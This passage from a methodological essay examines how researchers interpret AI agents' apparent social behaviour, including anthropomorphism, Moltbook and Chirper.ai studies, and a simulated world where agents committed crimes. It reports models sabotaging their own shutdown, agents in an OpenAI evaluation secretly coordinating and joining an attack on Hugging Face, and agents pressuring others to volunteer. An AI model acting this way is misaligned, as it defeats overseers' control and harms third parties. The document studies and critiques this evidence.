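| Playing a role | The prompt casts the player as a loyal colleague | A player with the same record, cast as a hard-nosed trader, has no preference |
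| Continuing a familiar story | Thirty rounds of mutual help read like a story that ends in loyalty | The preference reverses on a game show where allies usually betray each other at the end |
| Trained agreeableness | Training rewarded the model for pleasing whoever addresses it | The player favours whichever recipient made the last friendly request |
| A social motive | The player has a stable preference for this partner | The preference survives all these changes and predicts costly help in a new task |

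Instructions can affect a behaviour without mentioning it. In the study of models that sabotaged their own shutdown, ambiguous instructions partly explained what looked like self-preservation. Summerfield and colleagues suggest repeating such a conflict with a harmless story, for example by asking a model to recommend one dessert while telling it that another is better. If the model is just as inconsistent about desserts, there is no need to explain the shutdown results by a desire to survive.

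Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, use the idea of role-play to describe a chatbot in familiar psychological terms without attributing human traits it lacks. On this view, a researcher can say that the character is loyal and leave open whether the model is. Summerfield and colleagues compare the model to an actor whose performance as a gangster reveals little about their own desires and doesn't predict what they will do offstage.

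Unlike an actor on stage, an agent with access to real files can do real damage while playing a part. And if a model played the same loyal colleague in every setting, it would have a social disposition as defined here, because its tendency would be stable, whatever produced it. Role-play is therefore a rival explanation to a social disposition only if the behaviour changes with the role.

Agreeableness is the easiest of these explanations to overlook, because developers want their models to be pleasant. Its harmful form is sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's false belief. In the token study, agreeableness alone should benefit the partner and the newcomer equally, but it could produce a preference for the partner if only the partner had been sending friendly requests. Researchers can test this by having the software attribute the same request to the partner in half the runs and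 to the newcomer in the other half.

The names researchers give to parts of their software can hide all these alternatives. The computer scientist Drew McDermott attacked this habit in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). In a passage that *wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces, he objects to calling a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND", because the name assumes what the researcher has to show. He advises calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still believes that it understands. A team running the token study might store the total of past gifts in a variable called "friendship" and then report that friendship grew over 30 rounds. If the team reported instead that G0034 grew, readers would look for the formula and find that it only adds up tokens.

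### The opposite error

An observer can also be too suspicious of human terms. The primatologist Frans de Waal complained in the essay *What I Learned From Tickling Apes* that scientists allowed animals "favorite affiliation partners" but not friends. In *Are we in anthropodenial?* (1997), de Waal coined the word "anthropodenial" for blindness to the traits that people and other animals share. One of the essay's examples is Binti Jua, a gorilla who picked up a three-year-old boy after he fell into her enclosure and carried him to a door. Some scientists attributed this to a confused maternal instinct, because people had used a stuffed animal to teach her parental skills. De Waal replied that nobody would raise such doubts about a person who rescued a dog, even if that person had grown up around a kennel.

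De Waal also used the argument from simplicity, usually made against anthropomorphism, to defend it. When two closely related species act alike, he argued, the simplest assumption is that similar mental processes are at work. This doesn't apply to language models, which share no ancestor with us. They resemble people because developers trained them to continue human text, and that training rewards the resemblance whatever process produces it. According to *As Smart Emotional Apes We're Not Alone So Let's Get Over It*, De Waal accepted that anthropomorphism becomes riskier the more distant a species is from us.

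The complaint about double standards does apply here. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses what the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls anthropofabulation, the practice of judging nonhumans against an inflated picture of human ability. People also give out of habit, to settle debts, or because their role calls for it. If habit explained half of F among agents, it might explain half of it among people too. To claim that agents' bonds are shallower than human ones, researchers need to run the same controls on people.

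Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe two ways of underrating a language model. The first, which they call auxiliary oversight, is to assume that a model lacks an ability whenever it fails a test of that ability. In one study, people beat models at matching verbs to their subjects in heavily nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

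Researchers have made the same mistake with dogs. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, describe a test of whether dogs could keep track of a hidden reward. The dogs failed because they followed the container used to move it, but other tests now suggest that dogs can track hidden objects.

The other error Millière and Rathkopf describe is mechanistic chauvinism, which means dismissing an ability because the machine achieves it differently from a person. Whether a machine has an ability depends on how widely its method works. Millière and Rathkopf compare a model that has memorised a long list of sums with one that has learned a general method of addition. The first can't add, because it fails on sums outside its list, but the second can, even if no human adds that way.

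An agent may therefore have a bond even if the bond is stored only as a record in its prompt. If the record leads the agent to make sacrifices for one partner in many unfamiliar situations, it does much of what a bond does in baboons. If it affects the agent's behaviour only in the token game, it is more like the memorised list. The analogy with addition is incomplete, though, because there is no correct number of tokens to give. An agent that keeps all its tokens has not failed at anything, so researchers shouldn't assume that a better test would reveal a hidden preference.

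### Three views on mental words

Some writers prefer to avoid psychological terms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that even technical terms such as "reasoning" and "hallucination" can encourage unfounded assumptions, and cites work finding that phrases like "the model's reasoning" had led experts to overestimate AI systems. *AI and World Models* (2026) argues that people instinctively infer a mind in anything that can converse, and that this has created a major problem in how they use AI. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2023) takes the milder position that "believes" and "knows" are natural words to use about these models but need caution.

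Anthropomorphic words are hard to avoid completely. Heider and Simmel needed a few to describe their own film, because a purely geometrical account would have been too complicated to follow. Researchers describing a negotiation among eight agents need a few for the same reason.

Others keep the words but define them by function. Gupta and colleagues suggest that deception might mean systematically producing outputs that make an evaluator less accurate. This is measurable, but it would also cover a model that keeps repeating an honest mistake. They also offer a narrower definition, in which the model makes false statements that increase its reward despite having access to the correct information. Summerfield and colleagues similarly require evidence that the deceiver privately holds an accurate picture of the facts.

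A practical weakness of functional definitions is that readers remember the word and forget the definition. The "peer preservation" researchers had to explain publicly that the name described an outcome and not a motive.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a freer use of mental words in *The Intentional Stance*. He proposed treating a system as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and predicting its behaviour from that. People do this when they play against a chess computer and assume that it wants to win. For Dennett, if such predictions are reliable and no simpler description works as well, the system really does have beliefs and desires in the sense that matters. *AI and World Models* uses "intentional stance" to mean an unreliable instinct, whereas Dennett meant a strategy that must be justified by successful predictions.

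De Waal used anthropomorphism in a similar way. A researcher who suspects that chimpanzees give false alarms to distract others from stolen food can work out what would demonstrate deception, and then look for it. In the token study, if Agent 3 is Agent 4's friend, it should warn Agent 4 of a danger in another game, forgive one missed gift, and make sacrifices for Agent 4 when crates replace the tokens. If these predictions fail, the researcher should stop using the word "friend".

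With language models, the predictions need to be about costly actions, because predictions about what a friend would *write* will nearly always come true.

The three views can be combined because they suit different stages of the work. "Friendship" is a useful word for thinking up experiments, and Dennett's standard sets the conditions for continuing to use it. In titles and conclusions, where readers can't see the definition, a plain description of the act is safer.

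### Acting on weak evidence

One objection to this caution is that if agents may be colluding or deceiving their users, waiting for conclusive evidence could do far more harm than a false alarm. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that this concern is especially strong here, because these risks are new and hard to measure and therefore easy to neglect. They also see some merit in the argument that words like "deception" help policymakers grasp a risk quickly.

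They reply that action and description have different standards. Suppose a company sees a 10% chance that its pricing agents will collude, which would cost it $1 million. Monitoring that would prevent the loss costs $20,000, so it is worthwhile if the probability is above 2%. Closing the market costs $300,000, so it is worthwhile only above 30%. The company should therefore start monitoring and keep the market open. It should not announce that its agents collude, because that is probably false.

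Summerfield and colleagues add that lowering the standard of evidence when the stakes are high invites groupthink and confirmation bias, and that work that lacks credibility damages the whole field. They concede that AI is advancing fast enough to justify publishing some findings before every control is complete. A warning can be both early and accurate if it states how likely the danger is.

### Five sentences rewritten

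The third sentence in the table resembles the title of a paper that Summerfield and colleagues criticise. In that study, researchers asked models whether transcripts came from evaluations. Summerfield and colleagues object that sorting transcripts is different from knowing that one is being evaluated. The last sentence in the table makes the opposite error by dismissing more than the evidence allows.

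| As commonly written | Evidence | Rewritten to match |
|---|---|---|
| "The agents became friends." | An F of 1.8 in one game with one model (invented) | "In this game, agents running on Model M gave an old partner 1.8 tokens more than an equally generous newcomer." |
| "AI models are loyal to their own kind." | Four models, with an AI peer or a human employee at risk | "We found no significant difference between the models' protection of an AI peer and of a human employee." |
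| "Models know when we are testing them." | Models sorted transcripts into evaluations and ordinary conversations | "The models identified transcripts of evaluations more often than chance would predict." |
| "Talking to each other changed the agents' personalities." | Questionnaire answers before and after 30 rounds, with a solo control | "The agents' questionnaire answers shifted, but agents that worked alone showed about three quarters of the same shift." |
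| "It was only role-play." | F fell from 1.8 to 0.3 under a different role description (invented) | "Agents favoured old partners when we cast them as loyal colleagues, but much less when we cast them as traders." |

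## Learning from agent societies and incidents that had no controls

Many of the best-known claims about AI agents come from settings where nobody planned a comparison. Agents post on their own social networks, run for weeks in simulated towns, or do something unexpected in the middle of another task, and observers search the records afterwards. Such records can show that a behaviour is possible. For *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make agents with email and chat accounts misbehave, and one clear failure is enough to show that such agents can fail that way. The records are weaker evidence of how often a behaviour occurs elsewhere, and even weaker evidence of why it occurs, because the observers didn't control which agents met, what they read or what else changed.

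### Do linked agents influence each other?

Chirper.ai is a social network, similar to X, on which every account is an AI agent. People write a short description of each agent, and the platform then runs it without further help (*Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents*, 2026). In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, Hashemi and Macy (2026) analysed 7 million posts that 32,000 of these agents wrote over about a year. They converted each post into a list of 384 numbers representing its content, averaged the lists for each agent, and compared the averages.

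Agents were 1.22 times as similar to others in their own cluster of the network as to randomly chosen outsiders. They may have followed agents that already resembled them (homophily), or they may have come to resemble the agents they followed (influence). Hashemi and Macy found that agents were 1.91 times as likely to follow agents that were already similar to them, so homophily explains some of the resemblance. The similarity between linked agents then grew about sixfold in a year. It also grew among the 4,805 agents that had no description, so shared descriptions can't be the whole cause. Hashemi and Macy say the growth is consistent with influence but acknowledge that their study doesn't establish causes.

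The sixfold growth needs a comparison with pairs of agents that never linked, because the agents in those pairs may have become more alike too. According to *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023), Chirper.ai ran on ChatGPT in May 2023 and its developers planned to switch to GPT-4. A new model would change the style of thousands of agents at once, whether or not they followed each other.

Averaging can also create similarity. Suppose that two agents have exactly the same interests and never change, but their individual posts vary a lot. The expected similarity of their averages after *n* posts each is roughly

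*a* / (*a* + *b*/*n*)

Here *a* is the strength of what the agents have in common and *b* is the variation between posts. With invented values of 0.1 for *a* and 0.9 for *b*, the similarity is 0.10 after one post and 0.61 after fourteen. If the study's averages accumulate posts over the year, some of the growth in similarity would occur even if no agent changed.

More accurate predictions don't prove that agents influence each other either. Hashemi and Macy predicted an agent's political leaning more accurately when they added its neighbours' posts and opinions to its description (a score of 69 instead of 64, where 100 is perfect). But if agents choose neighbours who already agree with them, the neighbours' opinions will help predict an agent's leaning even if no agent influences another.

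### Shuffling links and dates

Researchers can use the same records to calculate what chance would produce. To test for homophily, they pick two links at random, such as A follows B and C follows D, and swap them so that A follows D and C follows B. After many thousands of swaps, every agent still has as many followers and follows as many others as before, but the pairings are random. The researchers then measure how similar linked agents are in this shuffled network, and repeat the procedure until they have 999 shuffled networks. If linked agents are more similar in the real network than in all 999 shuffled ones, the P value is 1/1,000.

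Similar agents on Chirper.ai are linked more often than chance would predict, but this doesn't show that they prefer each other. Agents can search for posts by keyword, so one that writes about cats may mostly come across others that do the same. A fairer comparison is between the agents it followed and those it didn't follow despite seeing their posts.

To test for influence, researchers can keep the real links and shuffle their starting dates, using only dates when both agents existed. If the whole platform is converging, similarity will also grow after the false dates, but influence should make it grow faster after the real ones. Researchers can also match each linked pair with an unlinked pair that was equally similar on the day of the link and had written as many posts. If similarity rises from 0.10 to 0.60 in the linked pairs and from 0.10 to 0.50 in the unlinked pairs (invented figures),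 at most a fifth of the linked pairs' rise is due to the link.

One-way links allow another check. If A follows B but B doesn't follow A, influence should mostly move A towards B, whereas a new model or a popular topic should affect both. More than half of the links on Chirper.ai are one-way, so there is plenty of data for this.

None of these methods rules out that A followed B because A's interests were already becoming more like B's. An experiment could do so if the platform let agents follow whomever they like, then hid the posts of a randomly chosen half of the accounts each agent follows. If agents become more similar to the accounts they can see than to the hidden ones, reading the posts caused the difference.

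Comparing a number with a chance baseline can also change how it looks. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, studied Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026. When one agent commented on another's post, the other returned the comment in only 1.09% of cases, compared with 20–30% in human social networks. But a random network with the same 22,620 agents and 68,207 links would have a rate of about 0.013%, so the agents returned comments about 80 times as often as chance would predict. Very active agents meet more often by accident, so a network shuffled to preserve each agent's number of links would be a stricter baseline. The comparison with people also depends on the type of link. On Chirper.ai, another platform for AI agents, 42.8% of follows were mutual, similar to human networks.

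*Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), another study of Moltbook, identifies the lack of a human baseline as its most important gap. It suggests applying the same coding rules to a comparable part of Reddit, which would show whether a pattern is specific to agents or typical of online discussions about AI.

### Who was behind the posts on Moltbook?

Observers of Moltbook also have to work out whether an agent or a person was behind a post. Security researchers found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents the site claimed to have, and a fault let people post as any of the agents. Li tried to identify human-directed posts by their timing. The software that runs most of these agents wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, to read the forum and decide whether to post. A person can prompt an agent at any time, which should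 make its posts less regular.

Li's measure is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the intervals between an agent's posts divided by their average. Intervals of 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours give 0.18, while intervals of 0.5, 0.5, 1, 2 and 16 hours have the same average but give 1.7. Li classified 9,838 agents that had posted at least five times.

| Coefficient of variation | Li's interpretation | Share of agents |
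|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Influenced by a person | 54.8% |

Irregular posting is poor evidence of human involvement, although regular posting is decent evidence that a schedule controls the agent. If an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability *p* each time, the coefficient of variation of the intervals between its posts is √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts at half of its wake-ups scores 0.71 with no human involved, and it would have to post at more than three quarters of them for Li's method to classify it as autonomous. Moltbook also shut down for 44 hours during the study. An agent with 23 intervals of exactly four hours and one of 44 hours scores 1.4, so Li's method would attribute its posts to human influence unless the calculation leaves out the shutdown.

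*Form Without Function* (2026) provides direct evidence of this problem. Of the 100 most active agents that stayed on Moltbook, 99 acted at irregular intervals, but typically less than four minutes apart. One of them acted 58,995 times, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. These intervals include comments, which Li left out, but no person can type that fast.

Li tried to validate the method by testing whether timing was related to two other signs of human direction, promotional language and features of the owner's account. Neither relationship was statistically significant (P = 0.20 and 0.42). Li concludes that the signals capture different aspects of human involvement, but the result could equally mean that one or more of them doesn't measure it.

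The other check used the shutdown, after which agents had to log in again. Li reports that 87.7% of agents posting in the first six hours were irregular, and explains that regular agents had to wait for their owners to notice the outage. Elsewhere, Li says the share of regular agents was high over the first few days because they needed no manual setup and so resumed before people did. These explanations contradict each other, and a check that would count either order as confirmation provides little evidence.

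Li also traced six themes that had attracted attention, including consciousness, the crustacean religion and hostility to humanity, and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. However, timing could classify the first author for only four of them. Only 15.3% of all classified agents were regular, so four authors picked at random would include no regular one 51% of the time (0.847⁴), which makes the finding unsurprising. Most of the themes also became less common after the shutdown. Li takes this as a sign that they depended on people, but themes chosen for their early popularity would probably have faded anyway.

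Some of Li's other evidence is better. The phrase "my human", which many readers took as a sign of attachment, appeared in the platform's instructions to its agents, a plain case of steering. Four accounts wrote about a third of all comments, and when several of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, which is hard to explain without coordination. The popular story that a society of machines spontaneously founded a religion therefore lacks support, though Li's timing data don't prove that people wrote it.

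Even an agent that posts at perfectly regular intervals is under some human direction. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that people write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, some in much more detail than others. The timing of posts can show at most whether somebody intervened on a given day. Researchers could test how well it shows this by registering their own agents, leaving half of them alone and prompting the rest at random times. They would then know which agents had been prompted and when, and could count the method's errors.

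### The simulated worlds where agents turned to crime

In a simulated world, researchers at least know which model runs each agent. Fortune (2026) reports that the company Emergence AI built one, Emergence World, and ran it five times for up to 15 days, four times with a single model and once with a mixture. The crime counts in the table come from alphai.cz (2026), a technology blog.

| Model | Crimes | What happened to the agents |
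|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | All ten survived |
| GPT-5 Mini | 2 | Many died because they failed at survival tasks |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | All died within four days |
| Mixture | 352 | Seven died |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | All survived |

The table has only one observation per model, because each model was run in one world and the run is the unit of analysis. That is too little to rank the models' characters. An early arson can provoke retaliation and further arson, so hundreds of crimes may stem from one chance event. Claude's count of zero crimes is also weak evidence. By the formula for behaviour that never occurs, one crime-free world is compatible with crime in up to 95% of such worlds.

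The totals also depend on how long the agents lived. Gemini's and Grok's worlds both averaged about 46 crimes a day, but Gemini's did so over 15 days and Grok's over four. GPT-5 Mini's low count may partly reflect how few of its agents were still alive. Gizmodo adds that the experiment doesn't seem to define "crime", which makes these numbers hard to interpret.

A more basic objection is that the designers gave the agents the means to commit the crimes. Agents needed energy, which they could earn by socialising and exploring. According to IFLScience, they also received arson and theft as ready-made tools, although the rules discouraged using them. A language model that reads a list of possible actions may treat each one as part of a story it is supposed to act out.

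The objection is right that the list of tools limits what the counts can mean. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten agents each take 100 actions a day for 15 days and that five of the 100 available tools are crimes. Agents choosing at random would commit about 750 crimes, more than the 683 committed by Gemini's agents. Without the total number of actions and the list of tools, nobody can tell whether Gemini's agents were drawn to crime or avoided it.

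But the list can't be the whole explanation, since Claude's agents had the same options and committed no recorded crimes. Removing every harmful action would also make the world useless for studying harm, because an agent that can't steal hasn't shown that it is honest. A better design varies how the harmful action becomes available.

| Version of the world | What changes | What it would mean if arson stayed as common |
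|---|---|---|
| Neutral name | The tool is called "remove building" and has the same effect | The word "arson" isn't necessary |
| No ready-made tool | Agents find fuel and matches, and have a general action for using objects | Agents commit arson without a suggestion from the list |
| Enough energy | Harmless actions always provide enough to survive | Scarcity isn't necessary |

The original and each version need several worlds, with at least four of each for an exact test. The worlds may not have to run for long. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports the researchers' view that agents turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct traits, but Grok's agents did so in less than four days. Longer runs also give agents more opportunities for crime, so the researchers should compare crimes per living agent per day, and check whether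 agents with a long history commit more crimes than new agents placed in the same situation.

Whale Alert's *Study finds continuous AI agents in Emergence World developed coordinated arson* (2026) reports that Claude agents were peaceful among themselves but became coercive in the mixed world, alongside other models. They may have picked this up from the other models' messages, or they may have been responding to being robbed. To test this, researchers could put Claude agents among simple programs that steal at the same rate but never write messages. If the Claude agents became just as coercive, that would suggest they don't need to learn coercion from the other models' messages.

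### Agents that gave up their own scores

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents in a security evaluation at OpenAI exchanged messages on a shared board, although each was meant to work alone on its own task. They cooperated on projects that included an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that some agents had volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own scores but would give the others useful information.

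This looks like solidarity, because the agents seemed to give something up for others who couldn't repay them. Whether they gave up much is less clear. Many of the volunteers had almost used up the computing budget for their task. Others believed that a mistake had already disqualified them, so they thought they had nothing to lose. One reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." (It was wrong about the disqualification, but its belief is what matters for its choice.)

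Some volunteers came under pressure. Agents acting as recruiters looked for others with little budget left and urged them to take part. One agent had promised to run an experiment but tried to delay it by two hours. After another agent told it that the result would save hundreds, it wrote that it would keep its promise. Wijk and colleagues couldn't confirm that the experiment went ahead.

However, pressure doesn't explain everything. An agent called 49903 proposed a type of experiment, and several others that were near the end of their budgets soon tried it, before anyone organised recruitment. When its own turn came, 49903 still thought its score was worth protecting. It estimated that its experiment would help in fewer than 5% of cases and might carry a risk of more than 20%, so it withdrew.

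We can't tell from these cases how common self-sacrifice was, because nobody has counted how many agents were in a position to volunteer, how many were asked to, and how many refused. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied on AI agents to search them, though they say these agents were often unreliable. The searching agents also labelled the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack. By those labels, 21 cited helping peers or the group and 97 cited an interest in how the evaluation scored them. The labels overlap, nobody checked them closely, and they concern joining the attack, which is a different decision from giving up a score.

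### Three explanations and what they predict

The sociologist Or Rubin suggests three explanations in i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026), and stresses that all are hypotheses. One is that developers train models to be helpful and agreeable, so agents give in when others keep asking. If so, whether an agent makes a sacrifice should depend on whether others ask it to, and hardly at all on whether the sacrifice does any good. The recruiters' success fits this explanation, but it doesn't account for the agents that volunteered unprompted.

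Agents may also imitate human solidarity, which is common in the novels and newspapers they were trained on. People tend to make sacrifices when the need is great, and more readily when comrades ask, so agents that imitate them should respond to both. Their behaviour should also depend on whether the situation resembles a story about comrades. Some agents did call their experiments altruistic, but a model would take that word from its training text whatever the cause of its behaviour.

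The remaining explanation is training on a shared reward. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more frequent. Suppose that each solved task earns one point, and one of five agents gives up a 40% chance of solving its own task to share information that raises each of the other four agents' chances by 20 percentage points (invented figures). If training rewards each agent for its own result, the sacrifice lowers that agent's expected reward by 0.4 points. If every agent receives the group's total, the sacrifice raises its expected reward by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points, and training will reinforce it. The habit might then persist in a test where no reward is shared. If this explanation is right, sacrifice should depend on how much the group gains compared with what the agent loses, and requests should have little additional effect.

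OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives this explanation some support. The company believes its agents' unapproved collaboration began as a generalisation from training in which several agents worked together. But this statement is about communication, not sacrifice, and agents can train together without a shared reward. OpenAI also reports that agents adopted one another's goals, which fits the first explanation better.

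### Crossing group benefit with requests

An experiment can separate these explanations by varying the benefit to the group and the requests from peers independently. In this invented example, one agent works on a harmless task that it has an 80% chance of passing. It can run a test for its peers, but doing so lowers that chance to 40%. The agents are allowed to use the message board, because some agents in the real incident declined to take part on ethical grounds. If the board were not allowed here, a refusal to break rules would look like a refusal to help.

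In half of the runs, the test raises each of 20 peers' chance of passing by 10 percentage points, so the group gains two expected passes, while the agent loses 0.4. In the other half, the peers already have the result and gain nothing. Independently, three peers either ask the agent to run the test or send equally long messages about something else. The prompt describes the benefit in the same words whether or not they ask. The peers are scripted, so each run produces one independent decision.

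The table shows how often the agent would run the test under each explanation.

| Explanation | No benefit, no request | No benefit, request | Benefit, no request | Benefit and request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure and instruction-following | 5% | 60% | 5% | 60% |
| Imitation of human solidarity | 5% | 15% | 30% | 70% |
| Training on shared reward | 5% | 5% | 60% | 60% |

Only the request matters under the first explanation, and only the benefit matters under the last. Under imitation, the two interact, so a request has a larger effect when it would do some good. The request adds 40 points with a benefit and 10 without, a difference of 30. Detecting a difference of that size with 80% power would take about 52 runs of each of the four versions, or 208 in total.

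The agent might take a request as a sign that the test is useful after all. Researchers can check this by asking the agent, after it decides, how many peers it expected to benefit. They also need a version in which the agent is told that its own score is already lost. If agents volunteer only in that version, they aren't sacrificing anything.

A mixed result is quite likely, since a model can be both agreeable and trained on shared rewards, and together these could produce the same pattern as imitation. Changing the story while keeping the numbers the same would help to tell the explanations apart. If the peers become "parallel processes" instead of "teammates", sacrifice should fall a lot if the cause is imitation, but less if it is agreeableness or training on shared rewards.

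Only a comparison of training methods can test the last explanation directly. Researchers could train two copies of a downloadable model on the same group tasks, rewarding one for its own score and the other for the group's total, and then run both through all four versions of the experiment. If only the copy rewarded for the group's total makes sacrifices when the group benefits, shared reward is enough to produce the behaviour. If both copies do so equally often, shared reward isn't necessary, although it may still have contributed in OpenAI's model, which had a different training history.
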